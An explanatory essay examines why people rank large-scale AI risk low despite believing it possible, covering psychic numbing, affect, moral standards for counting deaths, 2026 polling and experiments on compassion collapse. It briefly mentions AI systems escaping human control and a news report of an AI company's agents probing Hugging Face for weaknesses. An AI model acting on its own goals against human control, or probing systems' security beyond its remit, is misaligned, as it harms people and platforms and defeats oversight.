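# Why people struggle to feel the stakes of large-scale AI risk

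## What it means to judge the stakes and to feel them

Many people now say that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people, or even end the human species. In a September 2026 poll, a majority of Americans saw some risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Yet few people put AI near the top when asked what concerns them most. Psychologists have explanations for such gaps, which they developed mainly by studying other disasters such as famine, genocide and nuclear war. The best known is psychic numbing, a loss of feeling in the face of mass death or overwhelming danger.

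Two questions need answers before anyone can say whether numbing explains the AI case. The first is where the gap lies, since a person can "take a risk seriously" in several different ways. The second is how strong a response the stakes call for. "Stakes" here means how much would be lost if the harm occurred, combined with how likely it is.

### Which harms, and how likely

Large-scale AI harm means harm that would kill or disempower very many people, up to human extinction. It could result from misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help design a pathogen, or from loss of control, if AI systems pursued their own goals and people could no longer stop them. In 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial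 Superintelligence* (2025) recounts. Biased hiring software and lost jobs are also AI harms, but people encounter them in daily life, so they raise a different psychological question.

AI researchers do not agree that the probability of extinction from AI is low. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The paper also reports that an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the question before an event on the subject. Their median was about 50%, though people who attend such an event are hardly representative of the public.

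Individual estimates of the risk range from almost zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at under 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is at 20%. With estimates this far apart, there is no agreed figure for judging whether the public is underreacting.

There are reasons to treat all these numbers with care. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that the researchers' framing of the question slants the answers. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which might leave most people alive, and it sets no deadline. Estimates also depend heavily on how much harm the question specifies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the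 median expert on one forecasting panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. An accident that killed 50 people would be terrible but far short of extinction, so someone who hears "62% chance of a major AI harm" and pictures the end of the world has badly misread the forecast.

### Believing, estimating, worrying, ranking, acting

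Suppose a pollster asks someone whether an AI catastrophe could happen, how likely it is, how worried they are, where it ranks among the country's problems, and what they have done about it. Any of these answers can be high while another is low, though people often treat them all as measures of the same underlying concern.

Believing that a harm is possible commits a person to very little, since they may think the chance is one in a million. Giving the harm a probability is a stronger commitment, but it is still an intellectual judgment, and a person can make it without feeling any worry. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) collected evidence that people's emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from their own assessment of it. Many people fear plane crashes that they know are very unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely and probably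 do more harm. People with phobias are the extreme case, because they typically know there is little to fear and are still afraid.

Ranking a risk as a priority differs from worrying about it because ranking compares the risk with other concerns. A person might sincerely rate their worry about AI at seven out of ten, but rate rent, a sick parent and the cost of food at nine. An issue's rank among the things a person thinks about or votes on is usually called its salience, and it can stay low while worry is high. Salience also depends on what other concerns the person has that week.

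People don't always act on a danger, even when they judge it serious and feel it strongly. A person may rank a danger first and do nothing because no available step looks likely to work, or because they doubt they could take it. Psychologists use the term efficacy for the belief that a step would work and that one could take it. People can also act without strong feeling, and most fasten a seat belt without feeling afraid. Since strong feeling is neither enough for action nor always necessary, a theory that traces inaction to a lack of feeling may be incomplete.

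The claim that people "don't feel the stakes" is, strictly, a claim about how much they worry. Evidence that they think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, or that they have more pressing problems, does not establish it.

### From Hiroshima to Darfur

The idea that people lose feeling when death comes on a huge scale goes back to the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In 1962 Lifton spent six months in Hiroshima studying the psychological effects of the atomic bomb. He wrote in Partisan Review (1970) that the work centred on long interviews with 75 survivors. He chose about half of them at random from an official list and the others because they had been active on atomic bomb problems over the years.

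Lifton concluded that survivors had shut down emotionally, and that this reversible response had protected them from a sense of complete helplessness. Alvarez (1970) quotes Lifton's account of this "psychic closing-off", whose unspoken logic was "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place". Lifton (1970) described psychic numbing as desensitisation to images dominated by death, and asked whether the whole age had become prone to it.

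Over the following decades he applied the term to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. In a 2022 conversation with Carroll, Lifton defined numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel" and blamed it for the public's slide from fear of nuclear war into complacency. In an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* page, he said that pure denial was no longer possible, because part of the mind still recognised that a nuclear holocaust could happen. In terms of the five questions, he was describing people who still believe in the danger but have stopped worrying about it.

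Lifton also thought that governments had contributed to the process. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987) describes a panel that American officials convened in 1956 to study how the public was reacting to the prospect of annihilation. Its members warned that stressing awareness of this prospect would weaken support for policies that risked nuclear war. They recommended a nationwide programme of calm discussion, but little came of it.

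It is unclear how much of this applies beyond Hiroshima. The interviews are evidence about survivors of the bombing. Lifton extended the idea to everyone else based on his reading of politics and culture, without measuring how much the public once felt and later stopped feeling.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon who studies how people perceive risk, revived the term and gave it a rather different meaning. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) asks why decent people repeatedly ignore genocide. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered about 800,000 people in 100 days while the United Nations dithered, and when Slovic was writing, the same thing seemed to be happening in Darfur. Slovic credits Lifton with the phrase but describes it as the numbing that let rescue workers function after the bombing, whereas Lifton's own account is about survivors. The numbing that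 interested Slovic had no such benefit and led to apathy.

Lifton and Slovic also propose different mechanisms. Lifton thinks the mind shuts out a feeling that is present or would otherwise arise, while Slovic thinks the feeling mostly never starts. Slovic argues that human emotional responses evolved to deal with visible, immediate dangers to oneself and a small group, and that a statistic about distant strangers does not trigger them. If Lifton is right about AI, people are suppressing a dread that might surface if something weakened the defence. If Slovic is right, there is no suppressed dread, and somebody would have to supply the images and stories that produce feeling. Each account may be true of different people.

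Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues had already used a narrower term, "psychophysical numbing", in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997) for the tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk in total. Experimenters can test that claim about valuation directly, whereas psychic numbing in the broad sense is closer to a group of related ideas. Slovic wrote that his account of genocide was incomplete and needed further testing.

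### Affect as a guide to judgement

Slovic's argument depends on affect, the quick feeling of good or bad that a thing evokes. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) point out how quickly the word "treasure" evokes a feeling. They propose that people use such feelings as a short cut. Assessing the risk of nuclear power properly would require accident rates, waste volumes and a comparison with coal. It is much easier to judge the risk by how one feels about nuclear power.

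If people judge a technology's risks and benefits by a single feeling, as proposed, the two judgments should move in opposite directions, even though a technology can easily be both risky and useful. Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported this pattern in 2000. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a passage about only one of the two qualities, and then rated both again. Those who read that a technology was very risky then rated it less beneficial, and those who read that it was very beneficial rated it less risky. Three of the four predicted effects appeared, but reading that the benefits were low did not raise the perceived risk.

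So the basic finding has held up, but Efendic and colleagues say their study cannot establish whether feeling produces it. People might instead reason that a dangerous technology is probably bad in other ways too. Participants also did not rate AI. If the pattern extends to AI, a person who finds a chatbot helpful every day might judge AI catastrophe less likely for that reason alone.

*Risk as Feelings*, by Loewenstein and colleagues, argues that affect can drive behaviour directly, as well as feeding into judgement as the usual view holds. It also argues that affect responds to things a calculation would ignore, such as how immediate the danger is. The paper distinguishes the dread people feel now from emotions they expect to feel later, such as regret. Expected regret keeps people buying insurance, but it may have less influence when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left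 to regret anything.

People could still feel strongly about AI risk. Earlier research reviewed by Loewenstein and colleagues found that two main qualities make a hazard feel risky. One is dread, which includes a sense of lacking control and of catastrophic potential. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to do their damage. A runaway AI system seems likely to score high on both. Theories of affect therefore offer reasons to expect both weak and strong feelings about AI risk, and only evidence about AI itself can show which effect is stronger.

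### Too weak by what standard?

To say that people respond too weakly is to say how strongly they ought to respond. The simplest standard is expected deaths:

expected deaths = probability × number of deaths

A 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive equals 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8,000,000,000), about as many as died in the Second World War on common estimates. At LeCun's ceiling of 0.01%, the figure is 800,000, the same as Slovic's figure for deaths in the Rwandan genocide. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, and the 80 million is an average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances.

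For someone deciding what to do, the total number of expected deaths matters less than how many of them an action would prevent. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 8 million expected deaths. If a policy had no effect on the risk, it would prevent none, however large the total, and ignoring that policy would not be a mistake.

Multiplying in this way assumes that every death counts the same, whether it is the first or the eight-billionth. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say they believe that, in most circumstances, "a life is a life". Slovic draws this assumption as a straight line, with the value of saving lives rising in proportion to their number. He also draws a curve that bends upward, which he considers defensible too. It bends upward because very large losses, beyond the deaths themselves, threaten the survival of a whole community.

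The philosopher Derek Parfit went much further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody agrees that each is worse than the one before. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and extinction would kill another 80 million, so in deaths the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. Parfit held that the second was very much larger. The survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and the Earth might stay habitable for a billion years, so extinction would destroy nearly all of the history that humanity could have had. On this view, counting a 1% risk of extinction as 80 million expected deaths badly understates it.

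Other philosophers would revise the figure downward, or refuse to calculate it. Jan Narveson argued that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about creating happy people. If so, future generations who never come to exist lose nothing, and Parfit's extra loss mostly disappears. John Taurek denied that numbers should count by themselves when we choose whom to save. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero for practical purposes. Under that rule, someone with LeCun's estimate could stop thinking about extinction from AI. Many people also believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers, which gives them some reason to put a nearer, smaller danger first.

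Calling a weak response a bias assumes one of these standards. A psychologist who reports that people "neglect" a large risk has therefore taken a side, sometimes without noticing. By Parfit's standard, nearly everyone alive underreacts to the risk of extinction, including most people who worry about it, but by Buffon's, a person who puts the chance at one in 20,000 and never thinks about it is being sensible.

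A more modest criticism is that people's reactions conflict with their own views. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that emotions often lead people away from what they consider the best course. If someone puts the risk at 1%, believes that all lives count equally and thinks that useful steps are available, but still ranks the risk below potholes, that ranking conflicts with their other beliefs. To show this, a researcher would have to ask the same person about all of these things, so a poll with a single question about worry is not enough.

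But it would be unreasonable to demand that feeling grow in proportion to the number of victims. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, whom Slovic quotes, said he would risk his life for one suffering man, but of a nuclear war he said, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." Nobody can, and anyone who did would be incapable of anything else. Slovic concluded that we could not rely on moral feeling alone to respond to mass death, and that laws and institutions would have to compel the response that feeling fails to produce.

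## What people say about AI danger and where it ranks among their concerns

The clearest evidence of a gap between people's beliefs about AI danger and their priorities comes from a poll that asked the same people about both. The Argument, an American online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

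Expecting AI to cause human extinction made little or no difference to whether a voter ranked AI among their top two concerns. About 2% of voters (27 minus 25) both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, which is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Another 4% put AI in their top two but did not call extinction likely, which is about one in 18 of the 73% who held that view. Rounding could shift these fractions a good deal, and the true rates may be equal.

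The "don't care" in the title overstates the data, though. A voter whose two choices are the cost of living and health care would give the same answer whether they ranked AI third or fifteenth.

### How much worry people report

Pollsters asked about the danger repeatedly in September 2026, in different words. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September about whether future AI systems could threaten human survival. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the widely reported 73%.

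That total is far higher than The Argument's 27%, but it includes people with weaker views. Anyone who thinks extinction is merely possible can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The stronger answers are closer together, with 38% very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll, 37% seeing a significant risk or worse in the Politico poll, and 27% calling extinction likely in The Argument's spring poll.

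It is unclear how literally respondents meant even the stronger answers. If the 17% figure is right, about one American adult in six thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, yet very few people live as if they believed that. Some of them probably chose the strongest answer to express dislike of AI or the companies that make it. Others may have had a distant date in mind, and someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 200 years can sensibly be more worried about groceries now.

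The polls also differ in which dangers people had in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A high figure for "concern about AI" therefore doesn't measure how many people fear losing control of it.

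Many people who report concern also want something done. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

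### The warnings of September 2026

Most of these polls followed a burst of public warnings from inside the AI industry. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI. News outlets were also reporting that OpenAI's agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two months before a major hack. President Trump dismissed the warnings about human survival and argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage.

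About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. That is fairly generous, given that 74% of people in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Worry about AI seems to have risen. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on a poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain in the week of the warnings. But in late September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Perhaps the warnings changed how people saw the distant danger without changing what they expected from AI in daily life.

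Since 2023, concern that AI will end humanity has risen among American liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. The Politico poll found a smaller split on a different question, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters.

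How human minds handle mass death cannot easily explain this split on its own, since liberals and conservatives presumably have the same kind of mind. Trump's dismissal of the danger may have limited concern among conservatives, or liberals may have come to associate AI companies with his administration. YouGov's two polls were three years apart, so they cannot show when or why the split opened.

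Older figures are a poor guide to the present. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans worried about AI little or not at all. This result isn't directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, because the two polls asked different questions. Answers to YouGov's repeated question suggest a much more modest change than the complete reversal those two figures would imply.

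### Letting people name an issue, and making them choose

Pollsters can ask people to name the issues that matter to them or to choose from a list. A list reminds people of issues they would not have brought up themselves, so it can make a minor issue look bigger. The number of items people may choose also affects the results, and for AI it seems to matter more than whether there is a list.

Few Americans name AI when pollsters ask for their top issue without offering a list of answers. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 2,779 registered voters in July 2026 which one issue they would most like to hear their district's congressional candidates talk about. Economic issues accounted for 29% of the answers. Pew published every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, down to foreign policy and Trump, and AI was not among them. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem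 facing the country. In one run of seven monthly readings on Gallup's trend page, the advancement of computers and technology never got above 1%.

In a July survey for Puck (2026), an American news outlet, voters chose the most important and second most important issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 2% and the first or second choice of 4%, compared with 45% for the cost of living.

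The figure for AI was much higher when people could choose as many issues as they liked. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October and asked about each issue in turn. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, against 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These figures probably cover only the 925 registered voters in the sample, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives 83% for the economy among all adults.

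| Poll | How people answered | AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, seven monthly readings | Own words, most important problem | 1% or less (all technology) | Government or poor leadership, 25–30% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Own words, one issue | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| Puck, July 2026 | List of 16, two choices | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Two top issues | 6% | Not given |
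| AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October 2026 | Each issue in turn, no limit | 35% | Economy, 85% |

The last two rows don't show a surge from 6% to 35% after the September warnings, because voters in the October poll could choose AI without giving up the cost of living, unlike voters in the earlier polls. Some of the difference may still be real. The Puck figure is also close to what people volunteer without any list, so including AI on a list seems to do little for its rank when people can choose only two issues.

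The same thing happens when two polls each ask about a single topic. About 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lower living costs to be one of Congress's highest priorities. The two goals look equally urgent when judged separately, but Puck's respondents, who had to choose, preferred the cost of living by about eleven to one.

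AI is not the only large danger that ranks low when people can choose only two issues. In the Puck survey, the environment and climate change got 6% and national security 9%. AI tied with taxes and finished ahead of abortion and education. Issues can still rank highly without directly affecting household costs. Political corruption got 30%, and the state of democracy, a very abstract issue, got 19%. On election day, 3 November, about 3 in 10 voters called the state of democracy the most important issue facing the country, second only to the economy at about 4 in 10, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

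People probably report some of their worry about AI under other headings. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for Gallup that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A driver with that worry could reasonably choose "jobs and the economy" from Puck's list. Conversely, many of the 35% who chose AI in October may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction.

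An event can quickly change where an issue ranks among people's concerns. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a report on the public's priorities, tracks the share of Americans who named abortion or women's rights when asked to list, in their own words, up to five problems for the government to work on. The share was 2% in 2020, before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, 16% at the end of 2024, and 4% a year later. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the polls gave little warning of how badly the end of Roe would hurt Republicans until it happened, and that the same might be true of AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis for concern about AI to rise.

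Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (April 2026) found that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

### Small protests and local votes

People's actions are harder to measure than their opinions, and there is little evidence on AI safety protests. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) included a photograph of people holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, with a caption describing them as "a small group". One photograph cannot establish the size of a movement, but this turnout was far smaller than the 48% of adults who told Public First that AI was already good enough and that development should pause.

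Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have provoked a much stronger response. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed building one in their community and 21% supported it. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution.

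This fits Slovic's account of feeling, which predicts that people respond to harms they can picture and ignore those they can't. But it doesn't prove that account, because a data centre differs from human extinction in several other ways. A resident can be nearly certain that a proposed building will go up and use electricity. The costs fall on the household budget, which was already the leading concern. Residents may also be able to stop the building by voting against it, but nobody can say the same about preventing extinction by holding a placard outside City Hall.

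Voting also takes less effort than protesting. Marking one more line on a ballot takes seconds, while a protest takes an afternoon and possibly a day's pay. No state put the pace of frontier AI development on the ballot, so the votes on buildings can't be compared with a vote on the larger danger. If one had, the 48% who favour a pause might have turned out to vote.

### What each explanation predicts

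People may rank AI danger low because they are numb to it, doubt it, feel helpless to reduce it, or have more pressing concerns. Each explanation implies different thoughts and feelings, and different changes that would lead people to rank it higher.

| Explanation | How likely the person thinks it is | How worried they are | What would raise AI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbing | Can be high | Low | Images and stories that produce feeling, or a weaker defence against it |
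| Doubt | Low, whatever they tell a pollster | Low | Better evidence, or warnings from people they trust |
| Helplessness | High | High, at least at first | A step that looks likely to work |
| Competing concerns | Can be high | Can be high | Cheaper groceries, an end to the war, or AI harm in daily life |

All four explanations predict that AI will rank low, so the 4% and 6% figures are not evidence for one over another. The data-centre votes aren't either, because a local building is easier to picture, harder to doubt, more costly to the household and easier to stop.

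If 38% of adults are very concerned about human survival, a simple version of numbing, in which people accept the danger and feel nothing, can't be true of everyone. But people who say they are "very concerned" may be reporting a judgement more than a feeling, and none of these polls measured feeling in any other way.

The share of voters choosing AI jumped to 35% when they could select as many issues as they liked, without having to pick it over concerns such as the cost of living. This gives some support to the idea that competing concerns crowd AI out. But people who feel numb to the danger, or half doubt it, could also have added AI to their list.

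Most people can name an AI policy they would support, and 91% told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important, but they may still feel helpless if they don't believe their own vote could bring the policy about. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI. A voter in that position could rank AI first and still have no obvious way to vote on it. This might also help explain why democracy, which candidates do campaign on, ranks so much higher.

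Doubt is the hardest explanation to establish, because it implies that people's survey answers may not reflect what they believe. Jain found that voters who expect extinction rank AI among their top concerns about as rarely as everyone else. This could be because many of them did not quite mean "likely", but they could also have meant it and felt nothing, felt dread but seen no remedy, or had more pressing problems, such as overdue rent.

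## Why concern may not grow with the number of victims

Psychologists have long tested the numbing explanation in experiments, though hardly any of these concern AI. They mostly used appeals for sick or hungry children and hypothetical decisions about refugees, and they tested two claims that are easy to confuse.

Psychophysical numbing is the idea that each additional death adds less feeling than the one before, so a billion deaths feel worse than a thousand, but nowhere near a million times worse. Compassion collapse is a stronger claim, that sympathy and help fall as the number of victims rises. If this is right, a billion deaths could feel less bad than one.

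### Four curves

Let v(N) stand for how bad N deaths feel, on a scale where one death counts as 1. For someone who feels every death equally, v(N) = N, and the graph is a straight line.

The senses mostly don't work like that. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change in a stimulus by its percentage. A second candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and none in a floodlit stadium. Fechner proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. S. S. Stevens later got a better fit with a power law:

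v(N) = N^b, with b below 1

For brightness, the exponent b is 0.5 in some studies, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suspected that people respond to deaths in a similar way. They cite an earlier experiment on how people perceive the death tolls of wars, which put b at 0.32. With that exponent, a war with nine times the deaths would seem only about twice as great (9^0.32 ≈ 2), not about three times as great, as they state.

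If the felt badness of N deaths is N^b, with b = 0.3, a million deaths feel about 63 times as bad as one (1,000,000^0.3 ≈ 63). A logarithmic curve such as v(N) = log(1 + N) / log 2 is even flatter at large numbers, because every tenfold increase in deaths adds roughly the same amount.

| Deaths | Every death equal | Power law, b = 0.3 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 10 |
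| 1 million | 1 million | 63 | 20 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 935 | 33 |

Unlike these curves, which never turn down, the one Slovic drew shows a collapse. Feeling is strongest for a single victim, weaker for two, and close to nothing once the victims become a statistic. He gave no equation, but v(N) = N^b × e^(−N/c) has roughly the right shape. This curve rises until N reaches b × c, then falls towards zero because the second factor shrinks as N grows.

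People seem to overestimate how much a higher death toll will sadden them. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (2015) describes research by Elizabeth Dunn and Claire Ashton-James on reactions to news of a deadly wildfire. People expected to feel sadder about 10,000 deaths than about five, but those who read the news were no sadder about the larger number.

The exponent b also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the experiment on wars, b rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when the researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, which made the response almost proportional to the number of deaths. A fixed limit in the brain, like the eye's response to light, shouldn't disappear when the units change, so it seems safer to treat b as a summary of how people answered one particular question.

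### Refugee camps, water planes and disease grants

If each additional victim adds less feeling than the last, the value of saving n people out of N in danger is v(N) − v(N − n), which shrinks as N grows. Suppose an aid programme can save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 or in a camp of 250,000. If v(x) = x^0.3, saving them in the small camp would be worth about ten times as much as saving them in the large one.

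In 1994, while Rwandan refugees were dying of cholera in Zaire, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 economics students to imagine they were officials in a small developing country, evaluating four programmes that cost about the same. Two would each save 4,500 refugees by providing clean water, one in a small camp and the other in a large one. The other two would repair roads and create jobs at home. The students compared each camp's programme with the roads and jobs programmes, but not with the other camp's. They used a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees. Ratings averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one.

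That gap is about two-thirds of a point on a 13-point scale. Points on a preference scale don't convert directly into value, but a gap this small is hard to read as a tenfold difference. When the researchers asked outright where it was better to save lives, about 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

The next experiment produced a much bigger effect. Another 162 students judged whether to send a plane with water-purifying equipment, which could keep about 1,500 people alive each day, to small and large camps. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. A reasonable fear that a little water would start a riot in a large, desperate camp can't explain much of the result, because students marked down the large camp just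 as much when it already had 93% of the water it needed.

In a third experiment, 165 students imagined chairing a charity and decided how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, and their median requirement rose from 9,000 for the least deadly disease to 100,000 for the deadliest. Another 28% named the same number every time, and their median was 100.

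Some of those rising demands could be reasonable. A charity might expect $10 million to save more lives when a disease has nearly twenty times as many victims, and wait for a better treatment if it didn't. The pattern also weakened when the students compared the treatments side by side and could see how many lives each would save. Most then ranked the treatments by the number saved, and about 16% ranked them by the percentage.

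### When others repeated the camp experiments

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the experiment on government programmes three times and the one on water planes twice, with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane result replicated both times. The programme result was reversed all three times, with people preferring to save the 4,500 refugees in the larger camp.

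These reversals weren't trivial. Partial eta squared measures an effect's size, here as the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with camp size once other factors are set aside. In the programme experiment, it was 0.14 originally and 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 in the reversed results. In the plane experiment, it was 0.55 originally, then 0.62 and 0.24. Three reversals in a row are hard to attribute to chance, so psychophysical numbing can't be a general law about how people value lives.

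Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the split, including the way people compared the options and a tendency to put one's own country first. The materials also differed. The page about each plane gave percentages. The plane would raise a small camp's water supply from 5% to 50% of what the camp needed, but a large camp's only from 5% to 7%. Participants may have thought that 7% looked poor. In the programme experiment, the camps differed only in size, and anyone who wanted a percentage had to work it out.

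People respond to percentages even when the numbers at risk are small. Slovic describes an experiment in which students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 people, or 147, than to one that would save 150. With so few lives at risk, numbness to mass death would not explain this preference. Slovic's explanation is that 98% is clearly close to the best possible result, while it is hard to tell whether 150 lives is a lot.

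Percentages also seem to matter less to people who already care about the cause. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, told 181 students about wood storks that had lost their breeding platforms in a hurricane. Volunteers would help 450 birds, out of a population of either 1,100 or 25,000. Students who didn't call themselves environmentalists would have given $14.46 on average when the population was small and $9.49 when it was large. Environmentalists would have given $18.08 and $19.00. The contrast between the two groups was statistically reliable for willingness to volunteer but not for money. The same pattern appeared when 212 other students read about either a single polar bear or the whole population.

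If this holds for other causes, numbing may be partly a result of low concern. Someone with no settled view about storks has to judge the appeal by its most noticeable detail, the percentage. A person who has thought about AI risk for years might be as unmoved by such details as the environmentalists were, but someone who first encounters the subject in a poll would probably be more affected by them.

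Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* reports that Bhatia and colleagues found fear and anger more often in news articles and social media posts that mentioned fewer deaths. Numbing could explain this, but so could differences in subject matter, since an article about one death is often about a murder and an article about 50,000 deaths is often about public health statistics.

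### One sick child or eight

Early evidence for compassion collapse came from studies in Israel by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (2005) and a companion paper, they asked people to contribute to a treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. Either way, the treatment cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). People gave far more to a single child from the group than to the whole group, and reported more distress about a single child. This preference depended on people being given the children's names, ages and photographs.

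Donors might have thought that eight families could raise the money more easily than one. To test this, Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between helping one of the children and helping the other seven, and 69% chose the seven. So people care about the number of children when they can compare the options, but they seem to overlook it when they see only one appeal.

In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people who had just earned $5 in an unrelated study the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and gave $2.38 on average. Others read statistics about millions of people short of food in several African countries, and gave $1.14. A third group read Rokia's story with the statistics added, which lowered the average gift to her to $1.43.

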